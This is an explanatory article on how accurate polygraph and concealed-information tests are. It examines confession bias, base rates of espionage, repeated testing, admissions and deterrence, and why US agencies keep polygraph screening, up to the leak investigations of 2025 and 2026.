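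The American government also has a stake in the results. In 2003, the Defense Department's polygraph institute both funded research and trained examiners. The National Research Council heard reports that agencies had stopped researchers from presenting their work or removed them from their posts, mostly in the early 1990s, but it did not investigate these reports. It found that studies' results differed little by source of funding, which is reassuring about the published studies but cannot show whether agencies withheld others.

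### How confessions inflate accuracy

Most studies of real cases rely on confessions, so they miss guilty suspects who pass and never confess. In an example from the National Research Council, 200 of 300 guilty suspects fail the test and 100 pass. Of those who fail, 30 percent confess, as do 10 percent of those who pass. A study of only those who confessed would include 60 who failed and 10 who passed, so the test would appear to catch 86 percent of guilty suspects when it actually caught 67 percent.

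| Guilty suspects | Failed | Passed | Share who failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 200 | 100 | 67% |
| Confessed, so included in the study | 60 | 10 | 86% |
| Did not confess, so left out | 140 | 90 | 61% |

The test catches 67 percent of the guilty suspects, but the study reports 86 percent. If the test caught 80 percent, the study would report 92 percent.

Iacono and Ben-Shakhar (2019) argue in *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* that the comparison question test's error rate is still unknown and that the quality of research has changed little since 2003. According to Honts and colleagues, the paper supports this with a thought experiment in which a test no better than chance seems highly accurate.

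An invented example shows how that could happen. There are 800 thefts, each with two suspects, one of whom is guilty. The examiner decides every result by tossing a coin. She tests one suspect, interrogates him if he fails, and tests the other only if the first passes. Guilty suspects always confess under interrogation and innocent ones never do.

- In 200 cases, she starts with the thief, who fails and confesses.
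- In 100 cases, she starts with the innocent suspect, who passes. She then tests the thief, who fails and confesses.
- In the other 500 cases, nobody confesses, so researchers cannot use them.

A researcher who studied the 300 solved cases would find 300 thieves who had failed and 100 innocent people who had passed, so the coin would appear to be right every time.

Honts and colleagues reject the thought experiment, arguing that it depends on untenable assumptions. Real investigations do differ from it, since police sometimes solve a case with other evidence or keep testing people after one has failed. The example therefore shows only how large the bias could be in an extreme case.

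Some evidence suggests that the bias is small. Krapohl, Shull and Ryan (2002), in *Does the Confession Criterion in Case Selection Inflate Polygraph Accuracy Estimates?*, compared guilty suspects who had confessed with guilty suspects whom investigators had caught in other ways. The test detected both groups about equally well. But if investigators stop pursuing suspects who pass, guilty people who passed would be missing from both groups.

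Honts and colleagues also cite two field studies that used pairs of tests, instead of confessions alone, to work out who was lying. Their correlations were 0.72 and 0.80, at least as high as the field average of 0.71. This is better evidence, but there are only two studies, and the critics dispute the method in one.

Confessions can also be false. The Center for Inquiry (2005) notes that some people trust the polygraph so much that after failing they doubt their own memory and conclude that they committed the crime. Researchers who treated such a confession as proof of guilt would count a false accusation as a correct result.

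Wrongful convictions provide a small check that doesn't depend on confessions. Honts and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Bonpasse of people later cleared of a crime, some of whom had taken polygraph tests before they were convicted. About 63 percent of those tests had supported their innocence, well below the 84 percent specificity that Honts and colleagues calculated from their whole collection. The 63 percent figure is probably too low, because prosecutors are more likely to drop a case against someone who passes, so people who failed are probably over-represented among those convicted.

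### Where the two sides differ

Much of the difference between the newer estimate and the older ones comes from the field studies. Honts and colleagues found a correlation of 0.64 in experiments and 0.76 in real cases, equivalent to AUCs of about 0.88 and 0.95. The AUC for experiments is close to the National Research Council's 0.85.

They attribute the better field results to motivation, since real suspects have more at stake. But in the experiments alone, offering volunteers a reward made no significant difference. Almost all the studies with the highest level of motivation were field studies, and most of those also relied on confessions. Their data therefore cannot show whether the field results are higher because real suspects care more or because researchers left out many of the test's mistakes. They call the field studies' uniform methods a weakness.

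Iacono and Ben-Shakhar, who criticize the test, stand by the National Research Council's conclusions, including that it performs better than chance, but they dispute claims that it is 90 percent accurate. Honts and colleagues leave out this position when they ask readers to choose between a useful but imperfect test and one that is no better than chance. The experiments are good evidence that the test works to some degree, but nobody has a trustworthy figure for how often it misjudges a real suspect.

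That figure would also vary between agencies, because each sets its own cutoffs. Honts and colleagues describe testimony in a 2016 criminal case that the FBI prioritizes catching liars and treats inconclusive results as signs of deception. Honts calculated that under this policy, 83 percent of innocent people who took the test would face interrogation.

### Recent work on concealed information

Most recent research on the concealed information test measures brain activity instead of sweating and breathing. Electrodes on the scalp pick up the P300, a change in voltage that begins about 0.3 seconds after a person sees something significant. A 2014 meta-analysis by Meijer and colleagues found large effects for skin conductance, breathing, heart rate and the P300. The P300 had the largest effect (*d* = 1.89).

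Knappe, Ullsperger and Kirschner (2025), in *Decoding deception with the P300*, repeated the P300 analysis with 54 sets of results and found a smaller effect of 1.59, equivalent to an AUC of about 0.87. Results varied so much that the predicted range for a new study's effect was 0.31 to 2.87, or an AUC of 0.59 to 0.98. Many of the studies tested only people who knew the hidden details and used a computer simulation to estimate how innocent people would score, so they cannot reveal unexpected reactions by real innocent people.

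One experiment in their review, by Funicelli and colleagues, shows how the test depends on memory. When participants had processed pictures of the details deeply, the test distinguished them from uninformed people with an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.76 after shallow processing. A thief in a hurry might also process details shallowly, which could make the test less accurate.

The polygraph's usual measures can also fail in some groups. *The effect of age-related decline in physiological activity on the concealed information* reports a small experiment in which breathing did not differ between people hiding an answer and people who did not know it. Skin conductance did differ (*d* = 0.63), but only 19 participants had usable readings.

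The table compares the main estimates. The last column assumes that the scores of guilty and innocent people follow bell curves of equal width, and that the cutoff misclassifies the same share of each group.

| Test and evidence | AUC | Share classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison question, 37 laboratory datasets (National Research Council) | 0.85 | 77% |
| Comparison question, 85 experimental datasets (Honts and colleagues) | 0.88 | 80% |
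| Comparison question, 50 field datasets (Honts and colleagues) | 0.95 | 88% |
| Concealed information, 13 laboratory datasets (National Research Council) | 0.88 | 80% |
| Concealed information, P300 only, 54 datasets (Knappe and colleagues) | 0.87 | 79% |

The rows are not strictly comparable because the reviews treated inconclusive results differently. Leaving aside the disputed field figure, the two tests are about equally accurate. The explanation of how the concealed information test works has more support, and fear is less likely to make an innocent person fail it. *Lie Detection*, a review in a psychology journal, concludes that even the best methods fall well below the legal standard of "beyond a reasonable doubt".

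### Why the better-founded test is seldom usable for screening

To run a concealed information test, an examiner must know the details of a particular event. In the theft case, the owner can tell the examiner that the watch was in a shoebox. When an engineer applies for a clearance, nobody suspects her of any particular act. The examiner may want to know whether she has ever passed secrets to a foreign government, but if she has, the examiner does not know the details.

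Examiners can sometimes search for a detail they don't know. In *The concealed information test with a continuously moving stimulus* (2024), Wolsink, Meijer and colleagues told some of their 81 participants the location of a fictional terrorist attack, then showed everyone a map with a moving dot. As the dot passed that location, the informed participants' breathing became shallower or slower and their skin conductance rose, while the uninformed group showed neither change.

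This could help investigators who already know that an attack is planned and need to find out where. It would be harder to use on the engineer. An examiner could read her a list of countries and look for a strong reaction, but she might react to China because her grandparents live there. Unlike in the watch example, the examiner would not know the true answer and so could not calculate the chance of a false accusation.

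The test might be useful after a known leak. If an agency learned that someone had handed over a document in a particular hotel, it could test everyone who had access to it. The questions would have to be about the meeting, because innocent employees would also recognise the document. This would be an investigation of a specific incident rather than routine screening.

In routine screening, examiners have to use a method that does not require them to know what happened, such as the comparison question test. They ask broad relevant questions, such as "Have you engaged in an act of sabotage?", and compare the reactions with those to other broad questions about past conduct. The National Research Council pointed out that lies may be harder to detect in screening than in a theft case, because the two kinds of question are more alike.

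## What happens when a fairly accurate test is used on a workforce that is almost entirely loyal?

Almost everyone who fails the test is loyal. If 10 of 10,000 employees were spies, a polygraph test set to catch 8 of them would also fail about 1,600 loyal employees, even if it were more accurate than researchers expect real screening to be. With a more lenient setting, far fewer people would fail, but most of the spies would pass.

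### Bayes' rule in odds form

Suppose an agency tests *N* employees, and a share *p* of them are spies. A test with sensitivity *s* flags *N* × *p* × *s* spies. If it also flags a share *f* of the loyal employees (1 minus the specificity), it flags *N* × (1 − *p*) × *f* of them. Dividing the first number by the second gives the odds that a flagged employee is a spy:

odds after the test = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × [*s* ÷ *f*]

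This is Bayes' rule in odds form, where the first bracket is the odds before the test and the second is the likelihood ratio. The size of the workforce cancels out, but the share of spies in it still affects the result.

A test result with a likelihood ratio of 5 is strong evidence against a criminal suspect who starts at even odds. If 1 employee in 1,000 is a spy, the odds start at 1 to 999, and the same result raises them only to about 1 to 200.

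### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, commissioned the National Research Council's polygraph review at the request of Congress (Fienberg and Stern, 2005, *In Search of the Magic Lasso*). In the review's best-known example, 10 of 10,000 laboratory employees are spies, and all 10,000 take a test with an AUC of 0.90. The Council calculated the results at three thresholds.

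| | Strict | Middle | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 340 | 39 |
| Likelihood ratio of a fail | 5 | 15 | 51 |
| Chance that someone who fails is a spy | 0.5% | 1.4% | 4.9% |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Chance that someone who passes is a spy | 0.02% | 0.05% | 0.08% |

At the strict setting, 1,606 people fail, including 8 spies, and the test cannot distinguish those 8 from the rest. Only 41 people fail at the lenient setting, but 8 of the 10 spies keep their access. The lenient test classifies 99.5 percent of employees correctly, while passing everyone would be correct for about 99.9 percent.

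Moving from the lenient to the strict setting catches 6 more spies and fails 1,559 more loyal employees, or about 260 for each extra spy. Because one spy can do enormous damage, that could be worthwhile if failing meant a few days of extra checks, but not if it ended careers. According to the National Research Council, a commission led by former FBI director William Webster found that the CIA once had "several hundred unresolved polygraph cases". The agency had in practice suspended those officers, sometimes for years, with "a devastating effect on morale".

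The number of loyal people who fail for each spy caught depends far more on how common spies are than on how accurate the test is. With 1 spy per 1,000 employees and a threshold that catches 80 percent of spies, the National Research Council calculated that about 740 loyal people would fail for each spy caught if the test's accuracy (AUC) were 0.60, and about 210 if it were 0.90. (The figure of 200 in the example comes from rounding.) If half of those tested were guilty, the test with an AUC of 0.90 would falsely accuse about one person for every five it caught.

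The same arithmetic applies to any test. *The politics of deceptive borders* (2019) examines iBorderCtrl, an automated lie detector for travellers entering the European Union. The paper uses a sensitivity of about 74 percent and a false positive rate of about 24 percent. At those rates, if 5 percent of travellers lied, about 14 percent of those flagged would be liars. If 1 in 1,000 lied, the figure would be 0.3 percent.

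### What is a pass worth?

Before the test, an employee in the example has a 0.1 percent chance of being a spy. Passing at the strict setting lowers that chance to about 0.02 percent, or 1 in 4,200. Passing at the lenient setting lowers it only to about 0.08 percent, or 1 in 1,245, because most spies pass too.

Real programmes seem to use lenient thresholds. The National Research Council cites Defense Department figures for 8,784 counterintelligence examinations, in which 290 people (3.3 percent) reacted significantly or disclosed something substantive. If a test with an AUC of 0.80 flagged 3.3 percent of people from their charts alone, it would catch only about a quarter of spies, assuming that the scores of spies and loyal employees follow bell curves of equal width.

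Yet the committee found that polygraph and counterintelligence officials widely believed that someone who passes is "cleared" of suspicion. It judged that Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, might easily have passed a series of tests like those the FBI gave its staff after his arrest. At the lenient setting in the table, a spy would have a 51 percent chance of passing three tests in a row, even if the results were independent. With an AUC of 0.80 and the same rate of false accusations, the chance would be about 80 percent. An agency that relaxed its other precautions after such results could be less safe than if it had never used the test.

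### How accurate would the test have to be?

Suppose an agency wants at least half of the people who fail to be spies. The odds after the test must then be even, so with 1 spy per 1,000 employees the likelihood ratio has to be 999. If the test catches 80 percent of spies, the highest tolerable false positive rate is

0.80 ÷ 999 = 0.0008, or 0.08 percent.

The specificity must therefore be about 99.92 percent. Among the 10,000 employees, only 8 loyal people could fail, compared with 1,598 in the example.

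If the scores of spies and loyal employees follow bell curves of equal width, this requires an AUC of about 0.998, with the two averages about 4 standard deviations apart. An AUC of 0.90 corresponds to a gap of 1.8. An agency could also reach the target with the existing test by making it extremely lenient, but it would then catch only about 1 spy in 250.

### How rare are spies?

The assumed rate of 1 in 1,000 is high. PERSEREC's database records about three new American spies a year. If they spied for five years on average, which is probably too long, about 15 of the spies who are eventually caught would be active at any time. The Federation of American Scientists' *Security-Cleared Population Continues to Shrink* (2016) gives an official count of 4,249,053 people with clearances in fiscal 2015. Known cases therefore suggest a base rate of about 1 in 280,000. If all 15 were among the 1.36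 million people cleared for Top Secret, the rate in that group would be about 1 in 90,000.

The National Research Council made a rougher estimate for the FBI, counting Hanssen as the one major spy caught among perhaps 100,000 agents in the bureau's history. This rate covers agents' whole careers, so the share spying on any given day would be lower.

Undetected spies would raise all these figures by an unknown amount. If there were ten times as many active spies as the known cases suggest, the rate would be about 1 in 28,000. A rate of 1 in 1,000 would require about 4,250 active spies, or 280 times the number suggested by known cases. Errors in the count of cleared people matter much less. GAO found that most of the inaccurate clearance statistics it checked were wrong by at least half, but doubling or halving the cleared population would change the estimate only by a factor of two.

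The next table applies the error rates from the Council's example to these base rates.

| Share of employees who are spies | Loyal people who fail per spy caught, strict setting | Lenient setting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (the Council's assumption) | 200 | 20 |
| 1 in 28,000 (ten times the known cases) | 5,600 | 550 |
| 1 in 280,000 (known cases only) | 56,000 | 5,500 |

The Webster commission proposed testing only the staff who could do the most damage, which it said "minimizes the risk of false positives". The National Research Council objected that this would reduce the number of false accusations, but not the chance that any particular accusation was false. The objection is right if spies are as common among those staff as in the rest of the workforce. If spies are concentrated in the most sensitive posts, as seems plausible, a failed test in those posts would be somewhat stronger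 grounds for suspicion, though still probably a false alarm.

The base rate also depends on the offence. Minor breaches are far more common than spying, so someone who fails the test is much more likely to have committed a minor breach than to be a spy.

### Is screening less accurate than testing about one event?

The AUC of 0.90 in the example is probably too high as well. Nearly all the good evidence on polygraph accuracy comes from tests about a known event, and the National Research Council concluded that screening is "almost certainly" less accurate. In screening, the relevant and comparison questions are more alike, and two employees who have made the same small mistake may react differently because they disagree about whether a broad question covers it.

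Few studies have tested this directly. The National Research Council discussed seven reports on screening in detail, and only four met its minimum standards.

The most favourable result came from a simulation of the Test for Espionage and Sabotage, which the Energy Department used to screen employees. Some volunteers committed a staged offence, and examiners then asked everyone general security questions. The test caught about 85 percent of the guilty and cleared about 78 percent of the innocent, for an AUC of 0.90. But the researchers had told guilty volunteers to confess as soon as an examiner confronted them. When an innocent volunteer failed, the examiner looked for another explanation for the reaction, and if he found one, the researchers could remove that person from the study. This made the test look more accurate by hiding some of the false accusations.

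Other simulations gave worse results. In the first of three experiments reported by Barland, Honts and Barger in 1989, examiners missed 66 percent of the guilty volunteers. Two small pilot studies of tests for job applicants ranked in the bottom quarter for accuracy among all the studies the Council analysed.

The only study of real screening covered 769 polygraph tests of applicants for security jobs at Atlanta's airport between 1995 and 1997. Examiners asked about convictions, bankruptcies and recent marijuana use, and judged the charts by general impression. The AUC was 0.81, well above the 0.5 expected by chance. But these questions had much clearer answers than "Have you ever revealed classified information?" The study also did not meet the Council's minimum standards.

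With an AUC of 0.80, the strict setting would fail about 3,600 loyal employees out of 10,000 to catch the same 8 spies.

In several simulations, examiners could sometimes tell that a volunteer was lying but not which answer was the lie, though other studies had better results. A spy who lies about foreign contacts might react to a question about sabotage instead, admit a trivial lapse in that area, and satisfy an examiner who never returns to the question about foreign contacts.

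### Can repeated or combined tests solve the problem?

An agency could test everyone twice and act only against people who fail both times. If the two tests make errors independently, their failure rates multiply. At the strict setting, 0.80 × 0.80 = 64 percent of spies and 0.16 × 0.16 = 2.6 percent of loyal employees would fail both tests, or about 6 spies and 256 loyal people.

If the agency averaged the scores from five independent tests, it could catch 8 of the 10 spies while failing only about 7 loyal employees. Accurate screening is therefore mathematically possible even when spies are rare, but this result depends on the tests' errors being independent.

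The results are unlikely to be independent when the same person takes the same kind of test again. A loyal employee who fears a false accusation may be even more afraid after failing once, and a spy who has trained to beat the test can use that training every time. If the pass-or-fail results have a correlation of 0.5 within each group, 58 percent of the loyal employees who fail the first test also fail the second, compared with 16 percent if the results were independent, and 927 fail both.

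| Procedure | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Chance that someone who fails is a spy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One strict test | 8 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Two tests, must fail both, independent errors | 6.4 | 256 | 2.4% |
| Two tests, must fail both, correlated errors | 7.2 | 927 | 0.8% |
| Average of five tests, independent errors | 8 | 7 | 55% |
| Average of five tests, correlated errors | 8 | 670 | 1.2% |
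| Average of unlimited tests, correlated errors | 8 | 425 | 1.8% |

The last three rows assume bell curves of equal width, and those with correlated scores assume a correlation of 0.5 between any two scores. Averaging a person's scores reduces random error but not error that repeats on every test, so even unlimited testing would fail 425 loyal people.

Nobody has measured this correlation in security screening. Some evidence suggests that certain people are more likely to be misjudged. The National Research Council describes research from 1980 in which innocent people were more likely to fail if their skin conductance often changed for no obvious reason, though a later study found no link between these changes and detection. In one set of training examinations, truthful African American examinees failed significantly more often than truthful white examinees, but another set showed no reliable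 difference. If these differences are real, repeated testing would accuse many of the same people again.

Combining different methods is more promising, because an employee's fear during a polygraph test should not affect her credit record. But a foreign intelligence service could choose a recruit with tidy finances and train him for the polygraph, so several checks could miss him for related reasons. The National Research Council found no study measuring whether the polygraph improves on the accuracy of a background investigation, and no serious research on screening that combines several methods.

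The number of errors also depends on how an agency combines test results. Doctors who want to rule out a disease may require every test to be negative, according to the National Research Council's account of medical testing. If an agency cleared only people who passed two independent strict tests, it would miss an average of 0.4 spies out of 10, and someone who passed both would have about a 1 in 17,600 chance of being a spy. But about 2,940 loyal employees would fail at least one test.

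Automated record checks involve a similar choice. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) models a system that flags people who match a minimum number of suspicious indicators. Raising the minimum sharply reduces false alarms. But once the minimum exceeds the number of indicators a real target typically matches, the system also misses more and more targets.

### Why medical screening can work better

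Doctors also screen for uncommon conditions with imperfect tests, and many of the patients they recall turn out to be healthy. A woman with a suspicious mammogram may have a biopsy, in which a laboratory checks a tissue sample for cancer. The first test only has to narrow down who needs the second, which is more accurate but too invasive or expensive to give to everyone.

In the polygraph example, a follow-up test of that quality would greatly narrow the group of 1,606 people who failed. If it correctly identified 90 percent of the spies and cleared 99 percent of the loyal employees in that group, about 7 spies and 16 loyal employees would remain, few enough for an agency to investigate thoroughly.

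No such test exists for espionage, according to the National Research Council. An agency can investigate everyone who fails, and may find unexplained money or a secret meeting. If it finds nothing, the employee may be loyal or a careful spy.

The polygraph is more useful when other evidence has already narrowed the search. Suppose an agency knows that one of 50 people leaked a document. At the lenient setting, with its likelihood ratio of 51, someone who fails has about an even chance of being the culprit, but the culprit has an 80 percent chance of passing. The National Research Council gives the example of several hundred detainees captured in Afghanistan in 2001, a large share of whom may have belonged to al-Qaeda. Interrogators could also have asked them about details of training camps that few outsiders knew.

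Routine screening of employees has neither advantage. As the committee understood it, further investigation at the Energy Department almost always cleared people who failed the examination, unless they had admitted something during it.

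## Why do security agencies keep polygraph screening?

Agencies keep the polygraph mainly because people admit things during the examination and because officials believe the prospect of a test deters spies and leakers. Both benefits could be real even if the machine could not detect lies. Nobody has measured how large they are. Officials also have institutional reasons to keep the test.

### How the policy developed

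The CIA has used the polygraph to screen its staff since the late 1940s. Taking polygraphs there "is like having breakfast", an official said in *25 Take Lie Tests as Pentagon Seeks Disclosure Source* (Halloran, 1982). The Defense Department gave 21,000 routine tests in 1983, according to Time's *To Catch a Mole*. By 2003, 11 federal agencies were using the polygraph to screen employees.

Congress barred most private employers from polygraph screening in 1988, mainly because of doubts about its validity. The government's exemption from that law extends to contractors who work on nuclear defence, for intelligence agencies or with top secret information. The exemption covers the jobs in which a failed test is least likely to be right, because spies are much rarer than dishonest shop assistants. Congress could justify this on the grounds that spies do far more damage.

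The Energy Department began screening staff with the polygraph in 1999. The year before, intelligence had suggested that China had stolen nuclear weapons secrets from the department's laboratories, and investigators suspected Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born scientist at Los Alamos. Officials disagreed about how to interpret a polygraph test he took in 1998. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage, and he pleaded guilty to one of 59 counts, unlawfully keeping national security information.

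The Department of Energy began by testing about 800 people, according to *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*, a 2009 Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress. Congress ordered the department to cover 13,000, then expanded the programme again in 2000, even though Energy Secretary Bill Richardson had said that testing 800 would be enough. In 2001 Congress partly changed course and told the department to take account of the review it had commissioned from the National Research Council.

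That review concluded in 2003 that polygraph screening offered "an unacceptable choice" between accusing too many loyal employees and missing too many serious threats. The department at first proposed to keep its programme anyway, but it ended routine screening in October 2006 after criticism from senators of both parties. Apart from some random testing, it then required a specific reason for a test, such as signs of a hidden foreign relationship, a leak under investigation or a posting to an agency that requires one. It expected to test 2,000 to 2,500 people, compared with more than 20,000 under the earlier plan.

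The Pentagon, by contrast, increased its polygraph screening in 2008. Government lawyers then advised that a memorandum from President Lyndon Johnson limiting polygraph use no longer bound federal agencies.

### Admissions

The best evidence for the polygraph's usefulness is what people say while taking it. The FBI told the National Research Council that it had given about 27,000 tests to job applicants between 1994 and 2001, and had judged more than 5,800 of them deceptive. These failures fell into three groups:

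- In about 2,300 tests, the applicant admitted something that ruled out employment.
- In about 1,700, the applicant revealed something missing from the application, and the FBI concluded that he or she had been deceptive.
- In more than 1,800, the applicant made no such admission, and the FBI relied on the chart or suspected an attempt to beat the test.

About two-thirds of the failures were therefore based on what the applicants themselves said. Security officials at several agencies said that the polygraph revealed more disqualifying conduct than background checks did. The Defense Department said that in its most significant cases, the polygraph examination brought out information that earlier interviews and investigations had missed. At the National Security Agency, adjudicators cared more about admissions than about test results, according to a 1983 Office of Technology Assessment study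 summarised by the Congressional Research Service.

These admissions do not show that the polygraph detects lies, because people also confess when attached to machines that do nothing. In a "bogus pipeline" experiment, researchers attach volunteers to an impressive-looking device, tell them it is a lie detector, and ask about something embarrassing. In a 1978 experiment, students received improper advance information about a test. Only 1 of 20 admitted this under ordinary questioning, compared with 13 of 20 attached to the fake machine. The groups were small, but chance would very rarely produce such a large difference.

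The device could not tell liars from truth-tellers, but it produced 12 more confessions because the students expected it to expose them. An invalid test can therefore still be useful for getting confessions, as long as people believe it works.

The National Research Council found no evidence that a real polygraph is better than a fake one at drawing out admissions. It suggested comparing real examinations with ones in which neither the examiner nor the examinee knows that the chart belongs to someone else. If both produced the same number of true admissions, the benefit would come from belief in the machine. The Council found no study that had made this comparison.

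Agencies could also have used their own files to study whether accurate charts lead to admissions, if they had recorded when in the examination people made each admission. An admission made before the test begins cannot result from an accurate chart, but one made after the examiner asks about a suspicious reaction might.

An agency benefits from discovering a serious crime, whatever prompted the confession. But using the polygraph to draw out confessions works best on people who believe the machine can detect lies, and a foreign intelligence service can teach its agents not to believe this. It also penalises candour. An applicant who admits to more drug use than he put on his form may lose the job, while another with the same history may get it by staying calm and not mentioning it.

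Some admissions are also false. In a 1991 experiment, researchers asked people about a minor theft they had not committed and showed them a strong reaction on a bogus polygraph. Seventeen percent then admitted to the theft. The National Research Council warned that agencies need to check confessions independently and cannot use the chart that prompted a confession as the check.

### Deterrence

A polygraph test might discourage a spy from applying or an employee from leaking, just as a sticker for a nonexistent alarm might discourage a burglar. The National Research Council thought this plausible but found no direct evidence for it.

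The committee heard about John Walker, a Navy radioman who spied for the Soviet Union. His handlers reportedly told him to refuse promotion to any post that required a polygraph test, and to retire if he could not avoid one. If the story is true, the test kept him out of some sensitive jobs. But he still sold secrets from other posts for nearly 20 years. The CIA's routine tests did not deter Aldrich Ames either.

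Supporters can cite drug testing in the armed forces, where drug use fell after frequent, random tests began. Random polygraph tests should also deter people more than scheduled ones, because employees cannot plan around them. But a urine test detects traces of the drug itself. A polygraph programme in which very few people fail probably misses most spies, and its deterrent effect may disappear once employees realise this.

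The prospect of a test may also keep away skilled, honest applicants who fear a false accusation. An agency could begin to measure deterrence by introducing random tests in some offices before others and comparing the offices' security violations. This would work better for common breaches than for espionage, which is too rare to compare between them.

### Public confidence and the lack of a better tool

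After a spy scandal, an agency cannot publicly describe most of its secret countermeasures, but it can announce more polygraph tests. The National Research Council thought that calls for more testing were partly meant to reassure the public. It found no evidence on whether such calls do reassure people, and warned that the attempt could backfire if the public did not believe in the test.

The claim that agencies have no better lie detector has more support. In 2003 the National Research Council found that no alternative had outperformed the polygraph, and the newer voice, face and text systems have not been shown to work in clearance interviews. But an agency can choose not to use a lie detector. Whether the polygraph helps depends on what it adds to the background investigation and how much harm its mistakes do.

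Security also depends on more than identifying disloyal people. A commission led by John Hamre, a former deputy defence secretary, recommended changes to management and technology at the nuclear laboratories that would make espionage harder to commit and easier to notice. Critics of the polygraph have proposed closer checks of financial and travel records, which continuous vetting now partly provides. These measures do not require an examiner to accuse an innocent person of lying. However, there are no published figures for how many spies any of them catches, so the evidence does not show that they would work better than polygraph screening.

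Defenders reply that the polygraph is only one part of a system. A panel that examined the Energy Department's counterintelligence work for a House committee in 2000 called the polygraph "an essential element" while accepting that its results were not definitive. This is a reasonable argument for investigating people who fail the test further, but a weak argument for relying on a pass.

### Two spies who passed

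Aldrich Ames began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985 and passed CIA polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991. He said his Soviet handlers had advised him to sleep well, stay calm and be friendly to the examiner. The FBI arrested him in 1994.

Ana Montes, who had practised in Cuba for polygraph tests, passed one at the Defense Intelligence Agency in 1994, about nine years after joining. A colleague reported his suspicions of her in 1996, and an agency investigator interviewed her but dropped the matter. She kept her access until the FBI arrested her in September 2001.

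These cases show that passing a polygraph test is poor grounds for trusting someone, but not how often spies pass. The polygraph did help expose Jim Nicholson, and spies who avoid a job because of it do not appear in the record.

Spies may not need special training to pass a polygraph, since a lenient test misses most of them anyway. The National Research Council found that people can deliberately alter every reaction the polygraph measures, and may be able to learn to do so successfully. Some examiners use seat pads to detect people tensing their muscles, but the council found no good evidence on whether examiners can reliably catch such attempts.

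### Rejected applicants and false confidence

Congress passed a law in 2010 requiring US Customs and Border Protection to give a polygraph test to everyone who applies for a law enforcement job there. In January 2017 the Associated Press reported that about two-thirds of applicants failed, more than double the average rate at eight other law enforcement agencies. It called the test a big reason about 2,000 jobs at the agency were vacant. The agency defended its programme by pointing to applicants who had admitted serious crimes.

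The border agency's failure rate was much higher than those of other federal programmes.

| People tested | Outcome counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Customs and Border Protection applicants, reported in 2017 | Failed | about 67% |
| FBI applicants, 1994–2001 | FBI judged them deceptive | 21% |
| Defense Department counterintelligence tests, reported in 2001 | Reacted significantly or disclosed something substantive | 3.3% |
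| FBI staff tested after Robert Hanssen's arrest | Result still unresolved | under 1% |

Applicants often answer questions about drugs and crime, while many employees answer only questions about espionage and security. The National Research Council concluded from its meetings with agencies that examiners probably also apply different standards to the two groups.

If a polygraph test wrongly classifies 22 percent of liars and 22 percent of truth-tellers, about the error rate in laboratory studies of known events, then about 80 percent of applicants would have to be lying for two-thirds to fail. If fewer were lying, either the test was less accurate or examiners used a stricter cutoff, and in both cases a larger share of honest applicants would fail. The Defense Department, by contrast, seems to use a lenient cutoff.

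An honest applicant might therefore fail at one agency and pass at another. No agency has published how many of its rejected applicants were honest. At the FBI, the most doubtful cases are the more than 1,800 applicants who failed without admitting anything, about 7 percent of all those tested.

False confidence in the polygraph is harder to measure but could be more dangerous. The National Research Council found that some agencies gave new employees full access after a polygraph test but before finishing their background investigations. Others told the committee that staff might watch colleagues less carefully where everyone had to take the test. In those cases, the polygraph would weaken the safeguards that might catch someone like Montes.

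### Why would officials keep a doubtful test?

One explanation is that officials risk more blame for removing a safeguard than for keeping an ineffective one. If a spy is discovered after an agency stops testing, Congress will ask why it stopped, but wrongly rejecting an applicant rarely causes a scandal. Ames, who had an obvious grudge, similarly argued in a 2000 letter from prison that officials can point to the polygraph as something objective when a decision about someone goes wrong.

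The evidence for this explanation is circumstantial. The Energy Department started screening after the Lee case, and the FBI tested hundreds of staff after the Hanssen case. Congress demanded far more tests than the Energy Secretary wanted. But these decisions could reflect a sincere belief that the polygraph works. The Energy Department's later cutback shows that an agency can reduce testing when it faces a critical scientific report, pressure from senators and opposition from scientists who would be hard to replace.

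The polygraph profession also has a stake in keeping the test. Examiners have their own training institutes, professional societies and trade secrets. The National Research Council recommended that organisations with no commitment to any particular technique should run future research. However, there is little direct evidence of how much examiners influence agencies' decisions.

Secrecy has made polygraph screening harder for outside scientists to evaluate. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University who had developed scoring software for the government would not give a National Research Council committee enough detail to check their claims. The committee also asked repeatedly for the Energy Department's manual on using polygraph results, but officials first said that it was restricted and later that it was unfinished. The CIA has defended its screening by citing classified research that outside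 scientists cannot assess.

Publishing a high error rate would also make the polygraph less useful to an agency if admissions and deterrence depend on people believing the test works. The National Research Council compared the polygraph to older lie-detection rituals, in which specialists with secret training got confessions because people believed in their powers. An agency may therefore have a practical reason not to find out how accurate its test is, though nobody has shown that any agency avoided research for this reason.

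Courts put little pressure on agencies to stop polygraph screening. Judges have generally been sceptical of polygraph evidence, and in *United States v. Scheffer* (1998) the Supreme Court upheld a rule that keeps it out of military trials. But in the earlier case *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, the Court left the substance of clearance decisions largely to the executive branch. An agency can therefore use a failed test to help decide whether to trust a soldier with secrets, even though he cannot use a passed test to defend himself at a court martial. The effect of this legal difference on agencies' use of the polygraph is an inference.

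### The search for leakers in 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration has expanded the polygraph's use against people who talk to reporters. In March 2025 Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem promised more tests to find leakers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon is latest agency to announce leak investigation* (2025). The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker reported that a Pentagon memo that month announced a leak investigation and provided for polygraph tests.

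The Pentagon tests soon caused conflict among senior officials. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened two of the most senior officers on the Joint Staff with polygraph tests. His team was later ordered to stop testing, The Spokesman-Review reported in July 2025.

The pause did not last. In October 2025, the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon plans widespread random polygraphs, NDAs to stanch leaks* described a plan for random polygraph tests at Pentagon headquarters. Everyone in the defence secretary's office and the Joint Staff would also have to sign a nondisclosure agreement.

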